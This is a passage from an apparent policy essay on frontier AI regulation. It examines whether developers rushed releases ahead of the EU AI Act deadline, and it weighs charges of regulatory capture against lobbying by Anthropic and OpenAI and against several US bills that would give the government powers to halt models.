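Releases did not cluster in late July and drop off in August, as they should have if developers had rushed to qualify for the longer deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, five days too late to qualify, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days too late. Google launched Deep Think a day before the cutoff, but it was a mode of Gemini 2.5 that Google had already announced in May. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently valued the two extra years less than a few extra days of work.

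They had good reasons not to care. The duties consisted mainly of documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, with safety assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models. The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced in July 2025 that they would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, so they were already planning to comply.

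An exemption for old models is also worth less in AI than in most industries because models go out of date so quickly. GPT-5 was no longer near the frontier by late 2026, well before its extra time would have run out. A fish caught before the Kiribati closure was worth as much as any other, but a developer that rushed out a model to escape a law would have to replace it within months with one the law covered. The exception is a model that helps build its successors. If a law exempted such a model from limits on automated research, its developer could gain an advantage that would last long after the model was obsolete.

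The European test therefore suggests that developers will not rush to avoid light duties, but it can't show how they would respond to a threat that could cost them billions of dollars. The test also covers only a handful of releases, and companies choose release dates for many reasons, including rivals' upcoming launches.

### Lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

Developers responded to the threat of intervention partly by trying to shape the law. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It told Politico that its draft bill contained proposals it had been advocating since June. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the same month. In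 September, Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. They made this charge against the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, because it would have overridden many state AI laws. Opponents called it "a giveaway to the AI industry" that would block responsible state laws (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to July, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

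OpenAI's blueprint has a different weakness, in that much of it would depend on work that others had yet to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's check on new models would be only as strong as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. OpenAI also proposed a new industry of private assessors, although government testers might be faster and more independent with only about five frontier developers to examine. OpenAI meant liability for severe harm to give the other duties force, but stated it as a single principle without a workable standard.

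Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, who would need no license, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The high threshold for a halt also deserves suspicion, because the June order might not have met it. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that one jailbreak was about to cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A company that has just lost its best products to an improvised order can sincerely support a halt power and still want one that is harder for officials to use. If such a law replaced the government's existing powers, developers could have less to fear than before. The July FRONTIER Act comes close to doing this, because federal officials could restrict a model on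 grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under that act.

The duties in these bills fall on the leading companies, so another common form of the charge, that big companies want rules to keep out small rivals, fits them less well. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent organization to assess them continuously.

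The companies have not controlled the result so far. None of the three bills from December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would go further than Anthropic's draft by putting a new federal regulator in charge of evaluations.

Lobbying makes developers' voluntary caution harder to interpret. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and in November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organizations. Outside evaluators may well catch problems that a company would miss or hide. But the companies chose these evaluators themselves and kept the right to redact some of what the evaluators publish, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have the government send its own. Drug companies held back price increases in 1993 under the threat of price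 controls, and a developer that admits evaluators of its own choosing may likewise hope to avoid less friendly ones from the government.
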